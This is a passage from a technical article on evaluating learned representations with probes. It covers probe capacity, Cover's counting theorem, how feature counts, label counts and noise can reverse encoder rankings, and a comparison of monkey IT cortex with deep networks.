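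It is reasonable to worry that high accuracy comes from the probe rather than the representation. In the speech study, the second probe for intent classification had at least 42 million parameters, almost half as many as a Base encoder, while the linear probe had a few thousand. Switching from the linear probe to the larger one more than tripled the spectrogram's accuracy. One safeguard is a control task, which measures how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels.

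The claim that a linear probe has minimal inductive bias is harder to accept. A linear probe has little capacity, but restricting it to flat boundaries is a strong assumption. The JetCLR comparison also shows that the choices left after this restriction can decide which representation wins.

Zaiem and colleagues argue for larger probes, partly because benchmarks that use weak ones give developers a reason to move task-specific processing into the encoder, which should be general, and so to build larger encoders than necessary. Developers may also abandon encoders that would have done well with another probe. In speaker verification, the compressed encoder DistilHuBERT had an error rate of 2.85 per cent with an ECAPA-TDNN probe. The best encoder with an x-vector probe, WavLM Large, had a higher error rate, 2.98 per cent, though it is 13 times the size of DistilHuBERT.

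They also found that larger probes use more of the encoder's layers. For emotion recognition, the linear probe took its input almost entirely from the highest layers, while ECAPA-TDNN also used low ones. When they fixed ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights to those learned with the linear probe, its average accuracy over four encoders was 68.6 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent with its own weights. The linear probe did not improve when it used ECAPA-TDNN's weights.

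The study found no sign that larger probes overfit their small training sets and fail on other data, a common objection to using them. Without further training, the speaker-verification systems had a lower error rate with the larger probe on Chinese speech (17.3 per cent against 19.3) and on singing (34.5 against 40.7). Emotion recognition accuracy improved from 46.4 to 49.4 per cent on a second English dataset, and from 21.0 to 32.2 on a collection without English speech. The last result is little evidence about either probe, because it is not much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four emotions.

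A classifier can be more accurate without being much larger. With MAE features, *Attention, Please!* raised accuracy from 66.7 per cent for a plain average over patches to about 72 per cent by adding a single learned query, a list of 768 numbers. Another of its attentive probes reached 70.3 per cent with a little over 200,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the ordinary linear probe, which scored 67.7 per cent. The linear probe scored lower because it had access only to a summary of the image.

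The two sides are largely answering different questions. An engineer who will put a recurrent network on top of the encoder learns little from a ranking based on linear classifiers, and the speech results suggest that such a ranking can lead to choosing the wrong encoder. A researcher who wants to know what information is already explicit in the encoder's output has good reason to limit the probe's capacity.

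Zaiem and colleagues define an ideal evaluation, independent of any one probe, as the lowest error that any probe within a fixed capacity limit can reach on the frozen features. Nobody can compute this error, because doing so would require training every known architecture for every encoder and task. They found no dependable substitute among scores that need no classifier. SUPERB had opened a track that would have approximated the ideal by letting researchers choose their own probes within a capacity limit, but no one had submitted an entry by the time of the study.

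## How the number of features and of labelled examples changes the score

A linear probe has at least one weight for every feature, so extra features make the training labels easier to fit but also give the probe more weights to estimate. The number of labelled examples determines which effect is stronger. Dillon and colleagues avoided this complication by comparing 1,000 learned features with 1,000 energy flow polynomials. Popular image encoders output between 384 and 8,192 features, and rankings often compare them without equalising that number.

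### Enough features can separate any labels

Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. There are $2^N$ ways to give each point one of two labels. A result usually credited to Thomas Cover's 1965 paper counts how many of these labelings a plane through the origin can separate:

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The count is the same for any points in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier proofs of this count.

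Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose a plane separates the existing points and also passes through the new one. Tilting it very slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling extends to two new ones. If no separating plane passes through the new point, the old labeling extends to only one. Forcing a plane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings that extend in two ways is $C(N,d-1)$. Hence

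$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1),$$

and since a single point has two labelings in any number of dimensions, repeating this step gives the sum above.

Dividing by $2^N$ gives the share of labelings that a plane can separate. It equals the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 100 points:

| Features $d$ | Share of labelings that a plane separates |
|---|---|
| 10 | about $3\times10^{-18}$ |
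| 40 | 2% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 98% |
| 100 | 100% |

Adding an offset to the plane increases the dimension $d$ by one, because the offset acts as the weight of a constant feature. The four-point example from earlier therefore has $N=4$ and $d=3$, and the formula gives 14 separable labelings out of 16. The other two are the product label $x_1x_2$ and its reverse.

Cover extended the count to curved boundaries by replacing $d$ with the number of adjustable coefficients. A quadratic boundary over 10 features has 66 coefficients. It can separate over 99 per cent of the labellings of 100 points, while a plane can separate almost none. A nonlinear probe can therefore have the same capacity as a linear probe on many more features.

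Once $d$ reaches $n$, a probe can fit any training labels perfectly, even random ones, so training accuracy is no evidence about the representation. Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, which means that some separating planes put it in one class and some in the other. For planes through the origin, if every separable labeling is equally likely, the probability is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$. With 100 training points, that is 10 per cent at $d=10$, 84 per cent at $d=50$ and almost 100 per cent at $d=100$.

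Real labels are not random, and Cover notes that the calculation ignores the clustering of real classes and the tendency of training methods to put the boundary midway between them. If the classes really do differ, a probe can do well on new examples with many more features than labels, although the extra features reduce its performance. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on a pattern-recognition website, is therefore too strict when it advises against having more features than training examples because such a classifier is not expected to generalise.

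### What each extra feature costs

We can calculate the size of that loss in a simple model. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the features be $z = y\mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each feature. The two class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $s = \lVert\mu\rVert$ is the distance from each mean to their midpoint.

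A probe given the true $\mu$ would predict the sign of $\mu\cdot z$ and be correct with probability $\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $s=2$ that is 97.7 per cent, regardless of the number of features. An actual probe has to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ labelled examples.

1. It averages the examples after flipping the sign of the negative ones, $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i z_i$. This equals $\mu$ plus an error with variance $1/n$ in each feature.
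2. Over $d$ features, the squared length of the error is about $d/n$. Little of the error points along $\mu$, so $\hat\mu\cdot\mu \approx s^2$ and $\lVert\hat\mu\rVert^2 \approx s^2 + d/n$.
3. For a new positive example, $\hat\mu\cdot z$ is Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\hat\mu\rVert$.
4. The prediction is correct when $\hat\mu\cdot z$ is positive, which has probability $\Phi(\text{mean}/\text{standard deviation})$.

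Accuracy is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

With $s=2$ and $n=50$, this gives an accuracy of 97 per cent for 10 features and 79 per cent for 1,000. The larger representation separates the classes as well as the smaller one, but the probe adds up a thousand small estimation errors instead of ten. With $n=5{,}000$, accuracy for the larger representation rises to 97 per cent.

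Strong regularisation doesn't remove this loss of accuracy, because it makes the weights of a linear SVM without an offset proportional to $\sum_i y_i z_i$, as in the feature-scale example. This sum points in the same direction as $\hat\mu$.

The number of labelled examples can thus reverse the ranking of two representations, such as a compact one with 10 features and $s=1.5$ and a large one with 1,000 features and $s=2$.

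| Labelled examples $n$ | Compact ($d=10$, $s=1.5$) | Large ($d=1{,}000$, $s=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 79% |
| 200 | 93% | 91% |
| 500 | 93% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 97% |

The ranking of the two encoders reverses at about 310 labelled examples, where their learning curves cross. Evaluators with 200 and 500 labels would therefore recommend different encoders, and each would be right for the number of labels they had.

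More features can also raise accuracy, if they add enough separation. A new feature whose class means lie at a distance $m$ from their midpoint adds $m^2$ to $s^2$ and $1/n$ to $d/n$. Differentiating the formula shows that a weak feature helps only if

$$m^2 > \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 2d/n}.$$

For $s=2$ and $d=10$, increasing the number of labelled examples from 50 to 5,000 lowers the smallest useful $m$ from about 0.13 standard deviations to 0.014, so features about ten times weaker become useful.

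37steps' *trunks example* describes a well-known extreme case that G. V. Trunk published in 1979. It uses the set-up above, with $\mu_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$, so every feature carries some information but later ones carry less. If the means are known, accuracy approaches 100 per cent as features are added. If a probe has to estimate them from 100 examples, the formula gives 95 per cent with 10 features and a peak of 98 per cent at about 155. Accuracy then falls to 82 per cent with 10,000 features and 56 per cent with a million. *Trunks example* presents the case mainly as a warning against careless use of standard procedures, since real features are seldom ordered from most to least informative.

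Fan and Fan (2008) proved a similar result for more general data in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. They showed that the worst-case accuracy of a classifier that ignores correlations between features is no better than guessing unless the signal is large relative to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The formula above behaves the same way, since accuracy is close to $\Phi(s^2\sqrt{n/d})$ when $d/n$ is much larger than $s^2$.

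Linear discriminant analysis has the further problem of estimating how all the features vary together. *High Dimensional Classification for Spatially Dependent Data with Application to Neuroimaging* (2020) cites a proof by Bickel and Levina that its accuracy falls to that of random guessing as $d/n$ grows without limit. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes this partly to the estimated covariance matrix becoming singular, and reports that ignoring the correlations between features works better in high dimensions. A probe that suits 50 features can therefore be a poor choice for 5,000.

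### Single-layer networks with thousands of features

In experiments by Coates and colleagues, labels were plentiful and more features improved accuracy. They trained several kinds of single-layer network, with between 100 and 1,600 hidden units, on unlabelled image patches. The SVM received four features per unit, one for each quarter of the image. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images, cross-validated accuracy generally rose with the number of units for every learning algorithm.

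The table gives their final test accuracies. K-means groups the patches around a set of centres. Its "hard" version records only which centre is closest to a patch, while the "soft" version records how close the patch is to each of the nearer centres.

| Learning algorithm | Hidden units | Features given to the SVM | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, hard | 1,600 | 6,400 | 68.6% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 1,600 | 6,400 | 72.4% |
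| Sparse auto-encoder | 1,600 | 6,400 | 73.4% |
| K-means, soft | 1,600 | 6,400 | 77.9% |
| K-means, soft | 4,000 | 16,000 | 79.6% |

The best earlier result in the comparison was 78.9 per cent, from a two-layer convolutional deep belief network. Increasing the number of units in soft K-means from 1,600 to 4,000 moves it from below that network to above it, with no change to the learning algorithm. A reader who saw only the 4,000-unit result might credit K-means with an advantage that came from the number of features.

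Coates and colleagues conclude that the number of hidden units may matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the network. Their evidence varies by dataset. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, all the methods with 1,600 units scored between 96.2 and 97.0 per cent, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the methods with 1,600 units differed by up to 9.3 points, while going from 1,600 to 4,000 units added only 1.7. However, the 9.3-point gap is between two ways of encoding patches with K-means, so it is weak evidence about the learning algorithms.

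They explain the benefit of size much as Cover's count would suggest, in that a large number of nonlinear features brings the data closer to being linearly separable, however the features were learned. The number of features also changed the effect of whitening, a preparation step that removes correlations between pixels in the patches. Whitening clearly helped the sparse Boltzmann machine with 100 units but not with many more.

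The same system did much worse on STL-10, which provides only 100 labelled images per class. With 1,600 units it reached 51.5 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for raw pixels. Coates and colleagues attribute the low score to the shortage of labels and suggest that their method works best with large labelled sets. This explanation is plausible, because the SVM had 6,400 features and only 1,000 training examples. However, Coates and colleagues did not report STL-10 results with fewer units, and the images also differ.

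Wang and Tan (2014) point out in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with C-SVDDNet* that a large set of patch features forces the designer to summarise each image coarsely, because the representation would otherwise become too long. They instead learned fewer patch features and kept more detail about where in the image each one occurred. Two systems can therefore give a classifier the same number of inputs but have very different numbers of hidden units, so anyone comparing them has to specify which number is held equal.

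### Four sources of error

A single accuracy score cannot show whether a representation lost accuracy because its features are hard to use or because the probe was trained on too few labels. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) divides a linear probe's error into four components that separate these causes.

- **Approximation error** remains even with the best possible encoder of the given architecture and the best possible linear probe.
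- **Usability error** arises because the encoder learned without labels, and its features may not be linearly separable by class.
- **Probe generalisation error** comes from training the probe on a finite number of labelled examples.
- **Encoder generalisation error** comes from training the encoder on a finite number of unlabelled examples.

The definitions involve encoders trained on unlimited data, so Dubois and colleagues have to estimate the components. They do this by changing the images used to train and test the probe, without retraining the encoder being evaluated. They measure four error rates on ImageNet.

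| Error rate | Encoder | Probe trains on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | same architecture, trained with labels | training set | training set |
| $R_2$ | the one under evaluation | training set | training set |
| $R_3$ | the one under evaluation | training set without 50,000 images | those 50,000 images |
| $R_4$ | the one under evaluation | training set | test set |

Approximation error is $R_1$, usability error is $R_2 - R_1$, probe generalisation error is $R_3 - R_2$, and encoder generalisation error is $R_4 - R_3$. They add up to $R_4$, the error in an ordinary evaluation. $R_3$ is measured on 50,000 held-out images that the encoder saw during training but the probe did not, so any increase in error from $R_2$ to $R_3$ comes from the probe.

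These estimates are imperfect because training error is an optimistic estimate of the error with unlimited data. The method also works only when the probe's training images are among those used to train the encoder, so it cannot analyse an encoder on a new kind of image, even though people often want to use encoders that way.

Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders, covering 28 training objectives and 20 architectures, and recorded 30 design choices for each. They trained linear probes on all the ImageNet labels and on much smaller sets, and tuned the regularisation for each. Among the best encoders of each year, usability error was the largest component at first, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error is now the largest. Much of a modern encoder's error therefore comes from the difficulty of learning a probe from a limited number of examples,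 even when there are over a million.

The study's most striking reversal is between two large encoders, SwAV and MSN. SwAV learns to predict, from one view of an image, which cluster another view belongs to. Here it uses a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, at four times the usual width. MSN learns to match partly hidden images to complete ones and uses a large vision transformer. The table gives their error components in percentage points, followed by their accuracies.

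| | SwAV | MSN |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Usability | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe generalisation | 19.9 | 12.6 |
| Encoder generalisation | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Accuracy, all labels | 76% | 74% |
| Accuracy, 1% of labels | 56% | 70% |
| Accuracy, three labels per class | 37% | 63% |

SwAV scores two points higher than MSN with all the labels, but 26 points lower with three labelled examples per class. A linear probe can separate SwAV's classes almost perfectly, but it needs many labels to find the right boundary. MSN's classes are less separable, though a probe can learn most of the usable information from very few examples.

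Dubois and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the four components. It assumes that probe generalisation error and 51 per cent of usability error grow in proportion to $(n_{\text{all}}/n)^{0.15}$ as the number of labels falls from $n_{\text{all}}$ to $n$, while the rest of the error stays fixed. Only the 51 per cent and the exponent are fitted, but the formula explains 94 per cent of the variance in held-out results. For three labels per class, it predicts 47 per cent accuracy for SwAV and 52 per cent for MSN. This order is correct, but the actual gap is much larger, so the components are better for predicting which encoder needs fewer labels than for predicting the size of the difference.

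Reversals of this kind are common at the top of the rankings. Dubois and colleagues divided the encoders into five categories by architecture and training data. In every category, the best encoder with all labels was different from the best with three labelled examples per class. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, reached 85.0 per cent with all labels and 62.9 per cent with three per class. Another version of MSN scored lower with all labels, at 79.9 per cent, but higher with three per class, at 69.8 per cent.

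### Whether more features cause the reversals

The wide SwAV network outputs 8,192 features and MSN's transformer outputs 1,024. With three labelled examples for each of 1,000 classes, the probe has 3,000 examples, so SwAV has more features than examples and MSN has fewer. This difference may explain why SwAV scores lower, but the counts alone are not enough to conclude that it does.

Across all 169 encoders, Dubois and colleagues found that representations with more features had lower usability error and higher probe generalisation error. When they compared encoders that differed only in the number of features, $d$, the coefficients on $\log d$ were $-3.9$ for usability error and $+3.8$ for probe generalisation error. The two effects nearly cancel when labels are plentiful. In a separate statistical model, having few features was associated with accuracy up to four points higher with three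 labels per class and up to one point lower with all labels.

Two extreme representations illustrate the trade-off. One gives every image the same features, so a probe performs equally badly on training and test images. The other gives every training image a feature of its own, so a probe fits the training labels perfectly but learns nothing about new images.

They argue that usability depends on the effective number of dimensions, which they measure by the rank of the features' correlation matrix. Features that repeat one another increase $d$ but not this rank. If an encoder collapses images into $K$ clusters, a linear probe can learn any labeling of those clusters only if the features span at least $K-1$ dimensions. This agrees with Cover's count, in which $K$ points need $K$ dimensions and the offset supplies one of them.

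The results for individual encoders are less regular than the overall trend. The table compares different widths of three encoders, with 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 output features. SimCLR and VICReg, like SwAV, learn to give two views of the same image similar features.

| Encoder | Features | All labels | 1% of labels | Probe generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 2,048 | 73.4% | 51.0% | 21.5 |
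| | 4,096 | 76.0% | 54.2% | 20.7 |
| | 8,192 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 19.9 |
| SimCLR | 2,048 | 67.3% | 42.7% | 17.8 |
| | 4,096 | 73.9% | 51.4% | 22.0 |
| | 8,192 | 70.9% | 47.8% | 24.8 |
| VICReg | 2,048 | 72.4% | 52.5% | 21.8 |
| | 4,096 | 74.7% | 59.8% | 22.1 |

Wider SwAV networks score higher with both few and many labels, and they have lower probe generalisation error. With three labels per class, the narrowest SwAV network scores 34 per cent, three points below the widest and nearly 30 below MSN. SwAV's size therefore cannot explain why it scores lower than MSN. The architecture is a more likely cause, since Dubois and colleagues found that vision transformers had much lower probe generalisation error than ResNets.

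The table also shows that comparing models of different widths can reverse their ranking. SwAV beats SimCLR at every width, but SimCLR with 4,096 features scores 73.9 per cent, half a point more than SwAV with 2,048.

Widening a network adds parameters as well as features. Dubois and colleagues provide a closer comparison with two SimCLR encoders that share the ResNet-50 architecture and 100 passes of training, but one has the usual 2,048 output features and the other has 8,192. The longer output reduced usability error from 11.6 points to zero but raised probe generalisation error from 19.6 to 30.0. Accuracy rose from 64.8 to 66.1 per cent with all the labels and from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent with 1 per cent of them, although shorter representations generally do better when labels are scarce.

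The opposite happened when Dubois and colleagues varied the number of features they read from the same trained encoder. A small vision transformer has a class token of 384 features in each block, and evaluators often join the tokens from the last four blocks to get 1,536 features. The table compares these two feature counts for two encoders, MUGS and iBOT.

| Encoder | Features | All labels | 1% of labels | Three labels per class |
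|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS | 1,536 | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| | 384 | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| iBOT | 1,536 | 76.7% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| | 384 | 76.9% | 66.0% | 56.3% |

Both readings use the same encoder weights. Adding the tokens from earlier blocks changes accuracy by at most 0.3 points with all labels, but lowers it by about eight points with three labels per class. The condition for a useful feature may explain why these results differ from SimCLR's. Training a longer output can produce features that each add enough separation to outweigh the noise they add. Tokens from earlier blocks may mostly repeat the information in the last block's tokens, and so add noise but little separation.

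### Matching the number of features

MUGS scores slightly higher than iBOT whenever an evaluator reads the same number of features from both. With three labels per class, however, reading 1,536 features from MUGS and 384 from iBOT misleadingly puts iBOT almost seven points ahead.

This remedy isn't available when encoders have different widths by design. Retraining them with equal widths would be the cleanest solution, but it takes a lot of compute and is often impossible for outsiders. Evaluators can instead shorten the longer representation after training, commonly in one of three ways.

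Subsampling keeps $k$ of the $d$ features at random, and the draw is usually repeated several times. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the $k$ directions in which the features vary most. Random projection replaces the features with their coordinates along $k$ randomly chosen directions. None of these methods needs labels, but they can lead to very different scores.

Suppose that, in the Gaussian model, the large representation from before, with 1,000 features and $s=2$, has its separation spread evenly over all its features. Keeping 10 features at random retains one hundredth of $s^2$, which reduces $s$ from 2 to 0.2. A random projection onto 10 directions retains the same fraction on average. PCA does much better in this case because the features vary most along the line between the class means, where the variance is $1+s^2=5$ compared with 1 in every other direction. The first component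 therefore captures nearly all the separation, provided there are enough unlabelled examples to estimate it.

| Representation | $n=50$ | $n=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, 10 features, $s=1.5$ | 92% | 93% |
| Large, all 1,000 features | 79% | 97% |
| Large, 10 random features or a random projection | 53% | 58% |
| Large, first 10 principal components | 97% | 98% |

With 5,000 labelled examples, the large representation scores higher than the small one when all its features are used, much lower when it is subsampled to 10 features, and higher again when PCA reduces it to 10. With 50 labelled examples, PCA raises its score from below the small representation's to above it. Matching the number of features therefore doesn't specify a single comparison, because the result also depends on how the features are reduced.

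PCA is biased toward the directions that vary most, which need not be related to the label. If ten other directions in the example had a variance above 5, perhaps because they recorded lighting or camera angle, the first ten components would leave out the class difference and the probe would do no better than chance. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows a different weakness in a simulation with 1,000 features, of which only about 10 distinguish the classes. The first two components separated the classes well when computed from 40 features that included the informative ones, but the separation got worse as the number of uninformative features grew.

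Rotating a representation before random projection does not change the expected result, because random projection treats all directions alike. But the result of subsampling depends on how information is distributed among the features. If one feature held all the separation in the large representation, a random draw of 10 features would miss it 99 per cent of the time. Average accuracy would then be about 50.5 per cent even with unlimited labels, compared with 58 per cent when the separation is spread out. A linear probe with a penalty on squared weights would score the same on both versions if it used all the features, because one version is a rotation of the other.

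Choosing the most informative features avoids such unlucky draws. Fan and Fan do this by testing how much each feature's average differs between the classes, and *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* recommends selection as a remedy for accumulated noise. But selection uses labels, which makes it part of the probe. The evaluator has to select features using only the training examples, or the test score will be too high, and has to count those examples' labels towards $n$.

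A more basic objection is that matching penalises representations for spreading information over many features. In the example, each feature of the large representation is almost useless alone, but the full set separates the classes better than the compact representation does. With 99 per cent of the features discarded, the score measures how well a small part works, which may not matter to someone who plans to use them all. The penalty applies mainly when the features complement one another, because a small sample contains almost all the information if they are largely copies.

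The objection is strongest when labels are plentiful and extra features take little storage. Matching makes more sense when the number of features is limited, for example by memory in a search system, or when a researcher wants to know whether one training method has an advantage apart from the size of its output. Comparisons between artificial networks and recorded neurons also need matching because an experimenter can record only some of the neurons and each recording is noisy.

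Two encoders with 2,048 features each can still differ widely in their effective number of dimensions, which is how many independent directions they use. Among the ResNet-50 encoders that Dubois and colleagues studied, a threefold increase in this number was associated with about ten points more accuracy, although a correlation across already trained encoders does not show that the increase caused the improvement. An evaluator who also equalised the effective number would remove a real difference between the representations, perhaps the one that made the better encoder more accurate.

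## How noise in the features or labels changes the ranking

Feature noise is random error in the probe's inputs, such as the variation in a neuron's response when an animal sees the same picture twice. Label noise means some training examples have the wrong label. Feature noise lowers the accuracy that even a perfect probe could reach. Random label noise doesn't change that limit, but makes it harder to reach with a finite number of training examples. Either kind of noise can reverse a ranking, because some representations lose more accuracy than others to the same noise.

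### A worked example of feature noise

Suppose that each of $d$ features has mean $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing the features by $\sigma$ turns this into the earlier Gaussian model with $s = \sqrt{d}\,\mu/\sigma$, so the ideal accuracy, reached by a probe that knows the class means, is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

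Representation A has 100 features with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$. Each feature predicts the class poorly on its own, but together they are accurate. Representation B has four features, which are much more precise, with $\mu = 0.11$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If a measuring device adds independent noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to every feature, $\sigma$ becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$.

| Features of A | Features of B | Added noise $\tau$ | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
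|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.2 | 97.5% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 65.5% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 65.3% | 83.7% |

B leads without added noise, but A overtakes it once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.046, which is less than half of B's own noise. When A has only four features, B leads with or without the noise.

Part of B's loss comes from the scale of its features. Multiplying them by 10 is reversible and does not change B's ideal accuracy, but noise of 0.2 would then lower that accuracy only to 98.5 per cent, and B would stay ahead of A. An experimenter therefore has to put two representations on a common scale before adding the same noise to both. If all features are scaled to a variance of 1, A overtakes B only when the noise has a standard deviation above 0.47. It does so because independent errors cancel better over A's 100 features than over B's four.

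The most misleading comparison takes A and B from different rows. With all of A's features recorded without noise and B's four features recorded with noise, A leads by 97.7 per cent to 83.7. With four features each and the same noise, B leads by 83.7 per cent to 65.3.

### Monkey cortex and neural networks

Neuroscientists face this problem when they compare partial, noisy recordings from a brain with an artificial network, whose features are all available and noise-free. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, corrected for both differences. IT, or inferior temporal, cortex is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

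The study used 1,960 generated images of 49 objects from seven categories, including cars, faces and fruits. The objects appeared at random positions, sizes and angles in front of random backgrounds. Two macaques saw each image 47 times, for a tenth of a second each time, while electrodes recorded the activity of IT cortex. Each recording site picked up several neighbouring neurons, and the site's average firing rate shortly after the image appeared was used as one feature.

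Three deep networks supplied the artificial features. The 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues and the 2013 network by Zeiler and Fergus have 4,096 features each. The third, HMO, came from Cadieu's research group and has 1,250.

The matching had four steps.

1. Keep 80 features from each network, to match 80 recording sites.
2. Estimate from the recordings how much the responses to one image vary between repetitions. A straight line, $as + b$, gives the standard deviation for an average response $s$.
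3. Rescale the network's features so that their variance equals the estimated variance of the neural signal without its noise.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(as + b)/\sqrt{T}$ to each feature value $s$, where $T$ is the number of repetitions averaged in the recordings.

The third step deals with units. For the 80 sites, $a = 0.14$, $b = 0.92$ and $T = 47$, so a feature value of 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The noise is added to the networks because nobody can remove it completely from the recordings.

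Cadieu and colleagues scored the representations by kernel analysis, which measures accuracy at many levels of classifier complexity. Scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction). The best network scored above 0.5 with all features and no added noise, but no network exceeded 0.35 after being matched to the cortical recordings in noise and number of features. Zeiler and Fergus's network then tied with IT cortex, and the other two scored below both. Without the matching, the best network would have appeared well ahead of the cortex. The matched result held at every level of complexity and for samples of 10 to 160 sites.

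IT cortex dropped from a tie for first place to third when the team used single neurons instead of sites covering several neurons, although the brain area and images were the same. The team isolated individual neurons from the same recordings and selected the 40 with the most consistent responses, this time with six repetitions per image. They reduced each network to 40 features and added the larger amount of noise found in single neurons, a standard deviation of 0.60 for a feature value of 1. Zeiler and Fergus's network now beat IT cortex, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network was slightly ahead of the cortex, and only HMO was behind it. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that a site covering several neurons averages out some of their individual noise, along with variation unrelated to the object's category.

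They also tested their noise model on the cortex itself, comparing the effect of using fewer repetitions with the effect of adding the noise the model predicts for fewer repetitions. The modelled noise reduced performance more than the real noise did, so the matching lowers the networks' scores too much. The tie between the best network and IT cortex is therefore a cautious estimate of the network's performance. The cortex's lead over the other two networks is less certain, because some of it may come from the excess noise.

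A linear SVM trained on 80 per cent of the images and tested on the rest ranked the matched representations in a similar order to kernel analysis, and the single-neuron results were also nearly the same. With the SVM, only Zeiler and Fergus's network equalled the 80 sites. In this study, matching the number of features and the noise mattered more than the choice between an SVM and kernel analysis.

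### Wrong labels act like fewer labels

Label noise does not affect the features, but it makes the training set less informative. In the Gaussian model, a wrongly labelled example enters the probe's estimate of $\mu$ with the wrong sign. If a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the expected value of the estimate shrinks from $\mu$ to $(1-2\eta)\mu$. Its random error stays about the same size, so it is larger relative to the signal. Accuracy is then the same as with

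$$n_{\text{clean}} = (1-2\eta)^2\, n$$

correctly labelled examples. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, a training set is worth 36 per cent of its size, and with 40 per cent wrong it is worth only 4 per cent.

Noise can reverse the ranking of the compact representation (10 features) and the large one (1,000 features) from the discussion of feature counts. Both are trained here on 5,000 labels.

| Wrong labels | Equivalent number of correct labels | Compact | Large |
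|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 93% | 97% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 93% | 97% |
| 30% | 800 | 93% | 96% |
| 40% | 200 | 93% | 91% |

The ranking changes when about 38 per cent of the labels are wrong. A probe that only averages the examples is relatively robust to wrong labels, whereas a weakly regularised probe adjusts its boundary to fit individual wrong labels, and it can fit more of these labels when it has more features.

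### Three image encoders with wrong labels

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, show how large this effect can be with real encoders. They froze three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and fitted logistic regression to their features for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They gave a chosen share of the training images a random wrong label and left the test labels correct.

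Even when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, 60 per cent of the images of a given kind have the correct label, and each wrong label appears on about 4 per cent of them. A probe with unlimited examples could therefore still learn the right boundaries.

The default probe used $C = 1$, a common software setting. Wang and Zhang also tuned $C$ for each encoder over values from 0.001 to 100. They trained on 4,000 of the images and chose the value that did best on the other 1,000, whose labels they left correct. The table gives test accuracies averaged over three runs.

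| Encoder | Features | Default, no wrong labels | Default, 20% wrong | Default, 40% wrong | Tuned, 20% wrong | Tuned, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 68.3% | 49.0% | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 73.6% | 64.0% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 70.6% | 60.4% | 77.9% | 75.6% |

With correct labels, EfficientNet-B0 leads ResNet-18 by six points. With the default probe, it falls to last place when 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and trails ResNet-18 by 15 points when 40 per cent are wrong. Tuning the regularisation restores the original order, with EfficientNet-B0 seven points ahead.

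The tuned probes had 1,000 fewer training examples, but this makes little difference to the comparison. With the default penalty and the same 4,000 examples, EfficientNet-B0 scored 50.2 per cent and ResNet-18 scored 61.4 at the higher noise level. Tuning therefore added about 36 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 17 for ResNet-18. EfficientNet-B0's features still contained the information needed to recognise the images, but the default penalty was too weak to stop the probe from fitting the wrong labels.

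EfficientNet-B0 probably suffers most because it has two and a half times as many features as the others. Feature scale may also contribute. Wang and Zhang centred the features but did not standardise them, so the same $C$ may have been a weaker penalty for one encoder than for another.

### Removing principal components

Wang and Zhang wanted to find out which directions in the features the probe used to fit wrong labels. They trained the default probe on the first 2 principal components, the first 5, the first 10 and so on, up to the full number, and measured each probe's accuracy on the test set.

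The probe did best with all or nearly all of the components when the labels were correct, but with only about 40 to 100 components when some labels were wrong. The control used random projections, which do not favour the directions that vary most. The table shows the results when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong.

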